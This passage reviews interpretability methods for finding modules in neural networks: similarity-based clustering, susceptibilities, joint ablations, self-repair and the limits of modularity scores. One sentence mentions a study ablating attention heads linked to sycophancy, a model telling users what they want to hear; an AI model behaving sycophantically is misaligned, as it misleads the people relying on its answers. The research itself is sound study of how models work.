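The example was built to produce a disagreement, so we can't infer from it how common disagreements are in trained networks. Lange and colleagues looked for them in small feedforward networks that classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These networks had no attention and processed no tokens.

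For the first set, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, using nine random seeds for each of 30 training settings. They discarded 21 that classified fewer than 80% of test images correctly. Two smaller sets had 45 networks each, one with two hidden layers of 256 units and the other with five of 64. For every layer of every network, they computed all eight similarity measures and searched for the grouping of units with the highest modularity score, which measures how far similarity within groups exceeds what is expected by chance. They did the same with 100 untrained networks of each design.

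They then measured how well one grouping predicted another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both groupings always covered the same units in the same network, so any difference came from the similarity measure alone. On average, upstream measures agreed well with each other, as did downstream measures, but upstream measures agreed little with downstream ones. Normalising made little difference. The pattern also held in the wider and deeper networks.

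Two measures could produce different groups by accident, because a similarity matrix may have several good groupings. Lange and colleagues checked for this by scoring each measure's groups on the other measure's similarities. Interchangeable groups would have scored well, but the result was broadly the same as before.

Agreement varied around these averages with the strength and type of regularisation (constraints during training that discourage overfitting). The upstream measures agreed little even with each other when regularisation was light. With a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the groups they produced agreed moderately with those from the unnormalised downstream measures.

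Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, whereas the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. So if two downstream methods find the same groups in a transformer, that could reflect the architecture rather than anything the model has learned. An untrained copy of the same model would be a useful comparison. Training made the upstream and downstream groups slightly more alike, but they remained very different.

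Dropout raised the modularity score more than either weight penalty did, especially for upstream measures. This form of regularisation switches off a random share of units at each training step, between 5% and 70% in these experiments. Lange and colleagues had expected it to weaken the groups by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, so they concluded that units within a group had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. The effect was much weaker in the wider networks.

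A high score can therefore come from redundancy, which differs from what people usually mean by a module. Redundancy also complicates ablation, because removing one of several copies may do little damage.

Transformers may not show the same split between upstream and downstream groupings. Lange and colleagues thought it plausible that the two would align better in larger models with more structured tasks, and they were unsure whether digit classification has a meaningful modular solution. Their result is a reason to run both kinds of comparison on the same transformer units, since units that are grouped together upstream may not be grouped together downstream.

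### Hard cases

Suppose two units always fire together but have no effect on the output, because every later matrix multiplies their contribution by zero. Covariance puts them in the same group. Their output sensitivity is zero, so by that measure they have no similarity to other units, and Lange and colleagues' algorithm puts such units in a separate "unused" cluster. That seems right for an ablation map, since firing together doesn't by itself make two units a module, even if they carry information.

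Normalisation can make units with tiny effects look as similar as units with large ones. If two units each move the same output with a slope of 0.001, their raw similarity is 0.000001, but their normalised similarity is 1. A study that normalises its profiles needs to drop units with negligible effects first, or noise will produce spurious groups.

Two units can have the same effect without ever firing together. One might raise the logit of "are" after a plural noun, and the other after two names joined by "and". Their ablation profiles don't overlap when listed prompt by prompt. Their output sensitivity can still be high, because it depends on how the output would change if each unit's activation changed, including on prompts where the unit is silent. Averaging the logit changes over all prompts would also make the two profiles match.

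Whether the two units belong together depends on the purpose of the map. If the aim is to find everything that controls "are", they belong together because they are alternative routes to that output. But only one of them contributes on any given prompt, and there is no sign that they exchange information, so describing them as a single unit of computation would be misleading without further tests.

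Under absolute covariance, two units that never fire together can count as either identical or unrelated, depending on how often they fire. If each unit is active on a different half of the prompts, their correlation is −1, which the absolute value turns into perfect similarity. If each is active on a different 1% of prompts, the correlation is only about −0.01.

The last case is a pair of units with opposite effects, one raising a token's logit by 1 and the other lowering it by 1 on the same prompts. All of Lange and colleagues' measures count them as alike, because their clustering method requires non-negative similarities. This is arguably reasonable, since the two units jointly regulate one prediction. But removing either unit changes the prediction, while removing both changes nothing, so a group ablation would make the pair look unimportant. A map can avoid this by grouping units by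 absolute similarity and recording the signs separately.

### Profiles from changes in the data

A more recent kind of profile keeps the signs and involves no ablation. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares attention heads by how each would respond to a slight change in the training data. This response is called a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field.

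Let q be the original data distribution and q′ another one, such as computer code. A mixture of the two is

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

where h is a very small number. The method considers a cloud of weight settings close to the trained ones, in which settings with lower loss count for more. For a head C, let φ_C(w) be the rise in the model's overall loss when the weights move to w and only C's weights are free to move. As h increases, the cloud shifts and the average of φ_C changes. The susceptibility is the rate of that change at h = 0, up to a constant factor, and Baker and colleagues prove that it equals a covariance over the original cloud:

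χ_C = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. This makes the method practical, because nobody has to retrain the model on the new mixture. The researchers sample nearby weight settings by taking many small training steps with added noise, and record both losses at each one.

The same formula works for a single token y after a context x:

χ_C(x, y) = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ(x, y) − L)

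where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. Suppose three sampled changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the token's loss relative to the average by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Changes that damage the head also make the token less likely, which suggests that the head supports this prediction. Baker and colleagues call this expression. They call the opposite case, with a positive susceptibility, suppression. In practice they read the signs only after subtracting each head's mean.

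Susceptibilities are defined by changing the data and measured by changing the weights. Activations change only as a result, and no one sets them to chosen values, so susceptibilities are a different kind of evidence from ablation or any other perturbation of activations. They are closer to downstream than to upstream similarity, since both quantities in the covariance are losses.

The results go into a response matrix X, with one row for each dataset or token and one column for each head. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

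X = U Σ Vᵀ

which is a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern combines a list of weights over the rows (a column of U) with a list of weights over the heads (a column of V), and the matching entry of Σ gives its strength. Say heads 1 and 2 respond to code with +1 and to legal text with −1, and heads 3 and 4 do the reverse. One pattern reproduces the whole matrix. Its row weights contrast code with law, and its column weights contrast heads 1 and 2 with heads 3 and 4.

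A researcher can therefore group either the heads or the tokens. Heads with similar columns form a group of components, which is the kind of group needed to map the model's structure. Tokens with similar rows form a group of predictions that the heads respond to in similar ways. The two kinds of group are easy to confuse because both come from the same matrix.

### Groups of heads

Baker and colleagues' main result concerns groups of heads. They studied a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each, and no MLPs. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, centred and rescaled each head's column, and then analysed the layers separately.

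The strongest pattern was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It is little help in identifying groups, because all the heads respond together. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it split the heads into five with positive weights and eleven with negative ones. The five were exactly those that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. The positively weighted heads matched the known circuit in all four copies of the model, each trained from a different random seed.

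This is good evidence that the method can recover a real group of heads from a very small share of the variance. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown group, because the researchers already knew which heads to expect. For example, earlier ablations had linked three of the third pattern's five positively weighted heads to closing brackets. This match was less clear, and without those ablations it would be hard to know whether to trust the pattern.

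Susceptibilities also can't replace ablation profiles. Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after zero ablation, for two heads and two datasets, and found a negligible correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities carry new information. The difference may be partly due to the size of the change, since the sampled weights stay close to the trained ones while zeroing a head removes its entire output. The two methods could put the same heads into different groups.

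Cost is another limit, because each component needs its own round of sampling. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000, or roughly $13 per head, to cover all 384 heads of the open model Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, covering the nearly 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $6 million, before allowing for the model's larger size. The researchers think the cost can come down, but for now the method suits heads much better than neurons.

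### Groups of tokens

Two later papers from the same research group, Timaeus, mostly analyze the rows of the matrix. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gave each token in context a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head of the same small transformer. It then plotted the tokens at four stages of training using UMAP, which places tokens with similar lists close together. A cluster in the plot is therefore a group of tokens, not heads.

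Between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit was forming, tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from other tokens. The plots also showed an unexpected group, which the researchers named the "spacing fin". It contains mostly spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they cannot fully explain how. The behaviour does not obviously belong to a small set of heads, so a clear group of tokens may not correspond to a compact group of components.

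Wang and colleagues compare tokens to cells and susceptibilities to the activity levels of genes. Biologists call a set of genes whose activity rises and falls together a "gene module", so in this analogy a module is a set of heads, while the UMAP plots show types of token, which correspond to cell types. UMAP can distort large distances and make data look more evenly spread than it is, though the overall layout was similar across four training seeds.

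*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. The researchers computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and removed the uniform response that dominates the raw data. They then connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets of tokens with few connections to other tokens. The algorithm returned 510 clusters of tokens.

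The clusters depend on more than the token itself. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" fell into the same one. About half of the clusters (259 of 510) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on the larger Pythia-70M. When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the similarities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters were still much better connected than random sets of tokens. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, possibly because the sampling is noisier or because those models respond to more patterns at once.

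Some of this stability probably comes from the data. In Gordon and colleagues' theory, each token's list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the training text. The weights depend only on the text, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should get similar lists in any model that has learned the relevant patterns. The Pythia models all learned from the same text, so we would expect them to share token clusters even if they divide the work among their heads quite differently.

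To identify a module from a token cluster, a researcher would have to find the heads whose susceptibilities distinguish that cluster, then ablate them together and check that this worsens predictions more inside the cluster than outside it.

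## Removing units together: backup, shared pathways and interaction

Ablating units one at a time can miss a unit that matters only when another unit is gone. To find such cases, researchers ablate two units together and compare the joint damage with the damage from each removal alone. Write Δ(i) for the damage from removing unit i, and Δ(i, j) for the damage from removing both i and j. The interaction term is

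I(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

It is zero when the two damages simply add up.

Suppose units A and B can each perform the same function. Removing either one lowers the logit by only 0.02 because the other compensates, but removing both lowers it by 2.0. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.02 − 0.02 = +1.96. Clustering on single effects would miss this pair because both profiles are close to zero, and a study that drops weak units first would discard both units.

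Now suppose C and D are successive steps of one pathway, and D only processes what C passes on. Removing either step lowers performance by 1.0. Removing both also lowers it by 1.0, because removing one already breaks the pathway, so the interaction is 1.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −1.0. Clustering on single effects would probably group C and D correctly, but it could not show that they depend on each other.

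The choice of damage measure can make independent units appear to interact. Suppose a model gives two tokens equal probability, and two unrelated units each add 1 to the first token's logit. Removing one unit gives a KL divergence of 0.12 and removing both gives 0.43, which is more than the sum of 0.24, even though the logit changes add up exactly. This may explain part of a result in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which ablated ten attention heads linked to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint KL was 0.96 times the sum for one type of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others, which the study attributes to dependencies between heads. Accuracy can make the joint effect look smaller than the sum, because it stops falling once the model is guessing. Changes in logits are safer for measuring interactions.

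For three units, the interaction term is

I(i, j, k) = Δ(i, j, k) − Δ(i, j) − Δ(i, k) − Δ(j, k) + Δ(i) + Δ(j) + Δ(k)

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give the general formula for a group T:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|A|) · Δ(A)

The sum runs over every subset A of T, |A| is the number of units in A, and removing nothing does no damage. If any one of three units is enough to do a job, removing one or two does no damage, but removing all three might do damage of 2.0. Every pair then has an interaction of zero, while the three-way interaction is 2.0, so a search limited to pairs would find nothing.

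### Two opposite uses of "redundancy"

Kadem and Zheng use "redundancy" for the backup pattern, where removing either unit does little and removing both does a lot. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it for the opposite pattern, where removing both does less than the sum of their separate effects. That study ablated all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies particle jets. It called two heads in the first layer strongly redundant: removing them together caused a loss of 0.73 logits, while their separate effects summed to 2.24. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) also uses the word in this second sense for medical language models, as does *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) for triple ablations in a model of single cells.

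From here on, redundancy means backup, which gives a positive interaction. A negative interaction indicates shared dependence, which is called serial dependence when one unit feeds the other. The two heads in the jet classifier can't be in series because they run in parallel in the same layer, but a later step may need both of their outputs. To show that two units are in series, a researcher also has to show that ablating the earlier one changes what the later one does.

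It is also best to report the interaction itself, with its sign. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* divides the interaction by the sum of the separate effects. Its largest ratio, 0.68, came from an interaction of 0.12 and a sum of 0.18, so the study relied on the undivided values. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured non-negligible interactions between heads and MLPs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its relative measure uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish backup from shared dependence.

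### Self-repair and its causes

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a network compensate for an ablated part. Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task on which Li and Janson compared ablation methods. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the usual score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

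In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three lowers the score by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains how this can happen without any part of the model detecting a fault. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already predicting it. Once the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

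Other heads normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have predicted, and they do this less when the prediction is weaker. The study attributed 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads. They can produce a positive interaction even though neither can replace the name movers. For example, suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the score and a suppressor responds by subtracting 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Removing the name mover lowers the score by 1.5, since the suppressor then has nothing to suppress. Removing the suppressor raises the score by 0.5, a damage of −0.5. Removing both lowers the score by 1.5, so the interaction is 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = +0.5. The negative damage from removing the suppressor alone distinguishes this case from a backup.

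Normalisation is another cause, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. If removing a head reduces the stream's size from 10 to 9 before rescaling, a remaining contribution to the score grows from 3.0 to 3.3, even if no other head or neuron changes its output.

McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads showed self-repair, including some in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. The repair was incomplete and varied between prompts. According to *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), the 2023 and 2024 work attributed at most 30% of the repair to final normalisation.

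### How much models repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured each cause separately on the IOI task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the answer and wrote the remaining damage as

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads to the score and H is the actual fall in the score. R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in what all other heads and MLPs contribute, and N is the effect of final normalisation. With the ten strongest retrieval heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

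Repair fell sharply with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits, because removing the same number of heads from each would have done different amounts of damage. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12.

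One reason is that the smaller model's suppressor heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so reducing their suppression can restore more. The smaller model's other heads also responded more strongly. In a separate comparison at a loss of about 0.8 logits, reduced suppression offset part of the damage, and the other heads offset about 80% of the rest in the smallest model and about 9% in the largest.

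If this pattern is general, single ablations miss less in large models than early work on GPT-2 small suggested. However, the main comparison covers one task and models up to 12 billion parameters, and it used a second model family only to check the trend. It also tested groups of heads, so it does not show how much self-repair would distort the profile of a single neuron.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a later component always adjusts to an earlier one at a certain rate, and that ablation makes this adjustment visible by changing the earlier component a lot. Compensation would then not be a special response to damage. The suppressor heads fit this description well. The amount of compensation would also depend on the replacement value, so zero and mean ablation could give different interactions for the same pair.

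### Finding backups

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit if a researcher only knows each unit's own activation, slope and single-ablation effect. Their remedy is to remove a chosen set of units S and then measure how much more each remaining unit matters:

growth(u) = E(u removed after S) − E(u removed from the intact model)

E is the average size of the logit changes, weighted by how much they affect the model's original probabilities, and can be computed without correct answers. Before E reduces the two lists of logit changes to sizes, their difference equals the sum of all interaction terms that link u to units in S, including terms for three or more units, so the method doesn't have to test each combination.

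After the three name movers were removed, ranking the other 141 heads by growth separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94. Single ablation scored 0.60, and the best gradient method applied to the intact model scored 0.67. Average precision is a stricter test here because only eight of the 141 heads are known backups. It was 0.10 for that gradient method and 0.56 for the growth ranking, which still placed some false positives near the top.

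A larger disturbance alone does not explain the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the score and size of the output change. Removing these sets gave an AUROC of only 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the ablated block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

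The method requires someone to choose S. A study without labels could remove each community in turn as S and look for units elsewhere that become more important. This would reveal backups outside the community, but finding units that back each other up within it would still require separate tests.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Whether two units interact can depend on which other units are present. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, therefore tested every subset of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small, 1,024 subsets in all, using mean ablation for the heads left out. For each head, they measured how much restoring it improved the score for every possible set of other restored heads. They then defined three parts:

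- Unique: the smallest gain from restoring the head.
- Redundant: the gain when all the other nine are ablated, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergistic: the largest gain, minus the gain when all the other nine are ablated.

Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a smallest gain of 0.32, a gain of 0.47 on its own and a largest gain of 1.82. Its unique part is therefore 0.32, its redundant part is 0.15 (0.47 − 0.32) and its synergistic part is 1.35 (1.82 − 0.47).

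Two heads are synergistic if restoring them together helps more than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone, and redundant if it helps less. Measured by damage, this synergy is a negative interaction, which the jet study called redundancy. The table gives average values for pairs of roles, from the ten heads and from a second analysis of 26 heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect that "John" has already appeared, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name movers away from "John".

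| Pair of roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

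The first row is consistent with serial dependence, since S-inhibition heads use the output of induction heads, and the pattern appears in both analyses. In the ten-head analysis, duplicate-token and induction heads look like alternative routes to the same information, but that result comes from one pair and is much less clear across the 12 pairs in the larger analysis. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but their ten-head values show more synergy than redundancy for both roles, and their 26-head values show nearly equal amounts of each.

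Each pair's value is also the largest found in any context, including contexts where most of the circuit is missing. Noise and abnormal states can raise this maximum, so a high value does not mean that the pair interacts strongly in the intact model.

The paper's main finding is that some heads that seem unimportant on their own can raise the score substantially in the right context. Restoring head 10.0 alone lowered the score by 0.24, but restoring it in the most favourable context raised the score by 0.78. The corresponding changes were −0.05 and +0.53 for head 9.9, and −0.02 and +0.44 for head 4.11. Aghilar and colleagues say that patching one head at a time almost entirely misses these heads. But they patched by restoring one head while the other nine stayed ablated, so removing the same head from the intact model could still have a clear effect.

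Removing a unit and restoring it can give different results, as the two simple cases from the start of the section show. When two units back each other up, removing one does almost nothing, but restoring one recovers nearly everything. When two units are steps in series, removing one does full damage, but restoring one recovers nothing. A study that only removes single units will therefore tend to miss backups, and one that only restores single units will tend to miss pathways.

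### Does per-layer supervision reveal modules or create them?

Kerce (2026) argues in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* that ordinary training hides modules behind redundancy. He trained two small transformers, each with six layers and six heads per layer. One learned only from errors in its final prediction, while the other also learned to predict the next token after every earlier layer, with a lower weight on these extra losses.

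Kerce then ablated two heads in each model on 50 Winograd cases, where working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense. The change in the correct answer's probability had a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points in the ordinary model and 6.32 in the supervised one. He takes the narrow spread as a sign that the ordinary model compensated for the damage, and the wide spread as a sign of exposed modules.

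The design does not support that conclusion well. The ablated heads are in the last layer, where at most one MLP and the final normalisation can respond to their removal. A simpler explanation for the small effects is that these two heads matter little in the ordinary model. Other heads might carry the same information in parallel, but showing this would require ablating the heads together, and the study reports no interaction terms. It also uses the same head numbers in both models, although head 4 in one network need not correspond to head 4 in another.

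The often-quoted ratio of 23 between the average effects is weaker still, because it divides 1.15 by 0.05 and the 95% confidence intervals for both averages include zero. The capitalisation results are also inconsistent: the supervised model's drop is 11.4% in a table but 2.7% in a figure. In the same figure, ablating the two heads changed the gender results by −3.3% in the ordinary model and −0.2% in the supervised one, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. There was only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the results.

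Even a much cleaner experiment of this kind would show only that supervision can create modules, because the two networks have different weights. Supervision clearly changed how the model worked, since 26% of the supervised model's predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% of the ordinary model's. Kerce writes that modularity can be engineered "rather than merely discovered". To show that the ordinary model had hidden modules, he would have to find them in that model, for instance by removing suspected backups together.

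### The cost of testing pairs

A set of n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This is manageable for attention heads but not for the neurons of a large model:

| Units | Number of units | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in Kerce's models | 36 | 630 |
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 |
| MLP neurons in Kerce's models | 9,216 | about 42 million |
| MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | about 105 billion |

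At 1,000 runs per second, ablating every pair of Llama neurons on a single prompt would take more than three years, and testing all larger groups would take even longer. The ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied have 1,024 subsets, but 26 heads have about 67 million.

One way to save runs is to test combinations only within a community, as Shilov and colleagues did for neurons that promote the word "an". Another is to remove a chosen set of heads and measure how much each other head's effect grows. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations per prompt, two for each head and two shared by all.

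Gradients can reduce the computation further. Gong and colleagues also used them to estimate the effects, once with the name movers present and once without, and compared the two estimates. The AUROC was 0.938, almost the same as with real ablations. Because gradients cover every neuron at once, this is the most practical option for large models. However, their version used the known IOI score, so an unlabelled search would need a substitute, such as the log-probability that Shilov and colleagues use. Saturated units also remain a problem.

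For very small changes, the loss Hessian from the previous section directly approximates the interaction between pairs of units. It is unreliable for detecting dormant backups, which may respond only after a large change.

Sampling can reduce the number of runs needed for each pair, but not the number of pairs. Aghilar and colleagues estimate an interaction from four cases (both heads present, only the first, only the second, and neither) and use the same context and replacement values for all four, so that much of the noise cancels. For the 45 pairs among their ten heads, this reduced the variance by a median factor of 886. This overstates the benefit, because the baseline drew a new context for each of the four cases, which adds much avoidable noise. On an artificial task where the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on, sharing samples slightly increased the variance.

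## When a cluster is natural and when it is imposed

Clustering algorithms return groups even from noise, so it is easy to get communities from ablation data but harder to tell whether their boundaries come from the model or the algorithm. Researchers who study other networks, such as friendships, food webs and metabolism, have worked on this problem for about twenty years, and most of the methods used on transformers come from their work.

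### A score for dividing a graph

The best-known score for a division of a graph is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σ [ l / L − (d / 2L)² ]

where L is the number of edges in the graph and the sum runs over the groups. For each group, l is the number of edges inside it and d is the total degree of its nodes (a node's degree is the number of edges it has). The squared term is the share of edges we would expect inside the group if we rewired the graph at random but let every node keep its degree. For weighted edges, total weights replace the counts. This is the score that Lange and colleagues maximised, with similarities as the weights.

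Two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges in all. Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 7, so treating them as two groups gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357. Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0, so the two-way split correctly scores higher.

### The resolution limit

In larger graphs, the division with the highest Q can be wrong. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of 30 cliques arranged in a ring. Each clique is a set of five nodes that all have edges to each other, and one edge connects it to the next clique. The obvious groups are the 30 cliques, which give a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs gives a higher Q of 0.888.

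The reason is that Q compares the share of edges inside groups with the share expected by chance. The ring has 330 edges, and each clique has a total degree of 22. Merging two neighbours brings one more edge inside a group, which adds 1/330, or 0.0030, to Q. It also raises the expected share by 22 × 22 / (2 × 330²), or 0.0022, which is subtracted, so Q goes up. In a ring of ten cliques, the same merge would add 0.009 and subtract 0.020, so Q would go down. Merging raises Q only when the ring has more than 22 cliques, so whether two cliques count as one group depends on how many others are in the graph.

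The two triangles have the same problem. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) prove in *Modularity and random graphs* that the best division never splits a connected component with fewer than √(2L) edges. The joined triangles have seven edges. If we add 18 edges among other nodes, L reaches 25 and the best division keeps the triangles together. If we then delete the edge between them, they separate again. The highest Q hardly changes, because deleting one edge always moves it by less than 2/L. Two studies can therefore report almost the same Q but find different groups.

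Fortunato and Barthélemy show that maximizing Q can merge two groups that share a single edge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) edges inside. In a graph of neurons with ten million edges, this limit would be about 2,200 edges, or 67 neurons that all have edges to each other, so smaller groups could easily be merged into larger ones.

One remedy is to search again inside each group. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* tried this in 2014 on a ring of 24 cliques. In all three runs, the first level of the division merged cliques and the second separated them correctly. However, repeated splitting needs a stopping rule, because an algorithm can usually divide even a group that has no real parts.

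### The Constant Potts Model

Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, removed the dependence on the rest of the graph. Their Constant Potts Model compares each group's edges with a fixed density γ, called the resolution. Written with each edge counted once, a group with n nodes scores

(edges inside) − γ × n(n − 1)/2

where n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in the group. At γ = 0.5, a five-node clique scores 10 − 5 = 5, so two separate cliques score 10. Merged, they have 21 edges and 45 pairs, which gives 21 − 22.5 = −1.5. Merging only helps when γ is below 1/25, however many cliques the ring has.

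The drawback is that someone has to choose γ. It works as a density threshold, so two groups stay separate if the density of edges between them is below γ and merge if it is above. Suppose two tight groups have 40% of the possible edges between them, while a loose group elsewhere has only 30% of the possible edges inside it. Keeping the tight groups separate requires γ above 0.4, but keeping the loose group whole requires γ below 0.3, so no single value does both. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a related model. They knew of no principle for choosing its parameter in advance, and doubted that one global setting could find every community when sizes vary widely.

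Traag and colleagues call a method "resolution-limit-free" if rerunning it on any subset of its groups, without the rest of the graph, leaves those groups unchanged. They prove that the Constant Potts Model has this property and Q does not. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) objects that the property guarantees too little. A method that returned each connected component of a graph as one group would also have it, but would put the whole ring of cliques in one group.

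A good scoring function also needs a good search algorithm, since there are far too many possible divisions to check them all. The Louvain algorithm can return disconnected communities, which consist of pieces with no edges between them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found in *From Louvain to Leiden* that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Their Leiden algorithm guarantees connected communities. Shilov and colleagues use it with the Constant Potts Model, and the six granularity settings they pool are values of γ.

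### Random graphs and null models

Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a common rule that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 clearly indicates groups, but warn that Q means little without a comparison to random graphs. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral show why in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, using graphs of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of an edge, so there are no groups to find. Such a graph can still typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 edges inside each, compared with about 8 for a random division. With roughly 400 edges in total, Q is 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or about 0.49. This happens because there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some of them put many edges inside the groups by chance.

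Noise alone can produce a high modularity (Q), especially in sparse graphs. According to McDiarmid and Skerman, the highest Q of a large random graph with an average degree of k is almost always below 3.06/√k. That limit is about 0.1 at an average degree of 1,000, but at an average degree of 1 or less the highest Q approaches 1. A strict cut-off for drawing edges makes an ablation graph sparser, which raises the Q that noise can produce.

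A null model generates data that lack the structure in question but match the real data in other respects. Here, the right comparison is with the best division of a random graph. A random division of the real graph is far too easy to beat, because its Q is negative on average for any graph, as McDiarmid and Skerman show.

Even random rewiring is too weak a null for graphs built from similarities. If unit A's effect profile correlates at 0.9 with unit B's, and B's at 0.9 with unit C's, then A's and C's must correlate at 0.62 or more. Similarity graphs therefore contain many more triangles than rewired graphs, even when the data contain no groups. A safer null shuffles each unit's effects across prompts and then repeats the procedure, from computing similarities to clustering. If some prompts are highly sensitive to every ablation, the shuffle should preserve that sensitivity too. Otherwise,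 units will seem related because the same sensitive prompts dominate their profiles.

### Five criteria and four hard cases

A cluster might count as natural if it beats a null model, reappears in new data, persists as the resolution changes, works separately from the rest of the network, or makes the effect data shorter to describe. The table shows whether each criterion would reveal each of four common problems.

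| Criterion | Groups made of noise | A smooth gradient cut into pieces | A unit active everywhere | A unit in several groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density above a null model | Yes, with a suitable null | No | Partly | No |
| Stability under resampling | Yes, with fresh prompts | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence across scales | Not reliably | Yes | No | No |
| Separability under intervention | Yes | Only with tests across the boundary | Only if tested alone | Partly |
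| Compression of the effect data | Yes | If a gradient is an allowed description | If a shared profile is allowed | If overlap is allowed |

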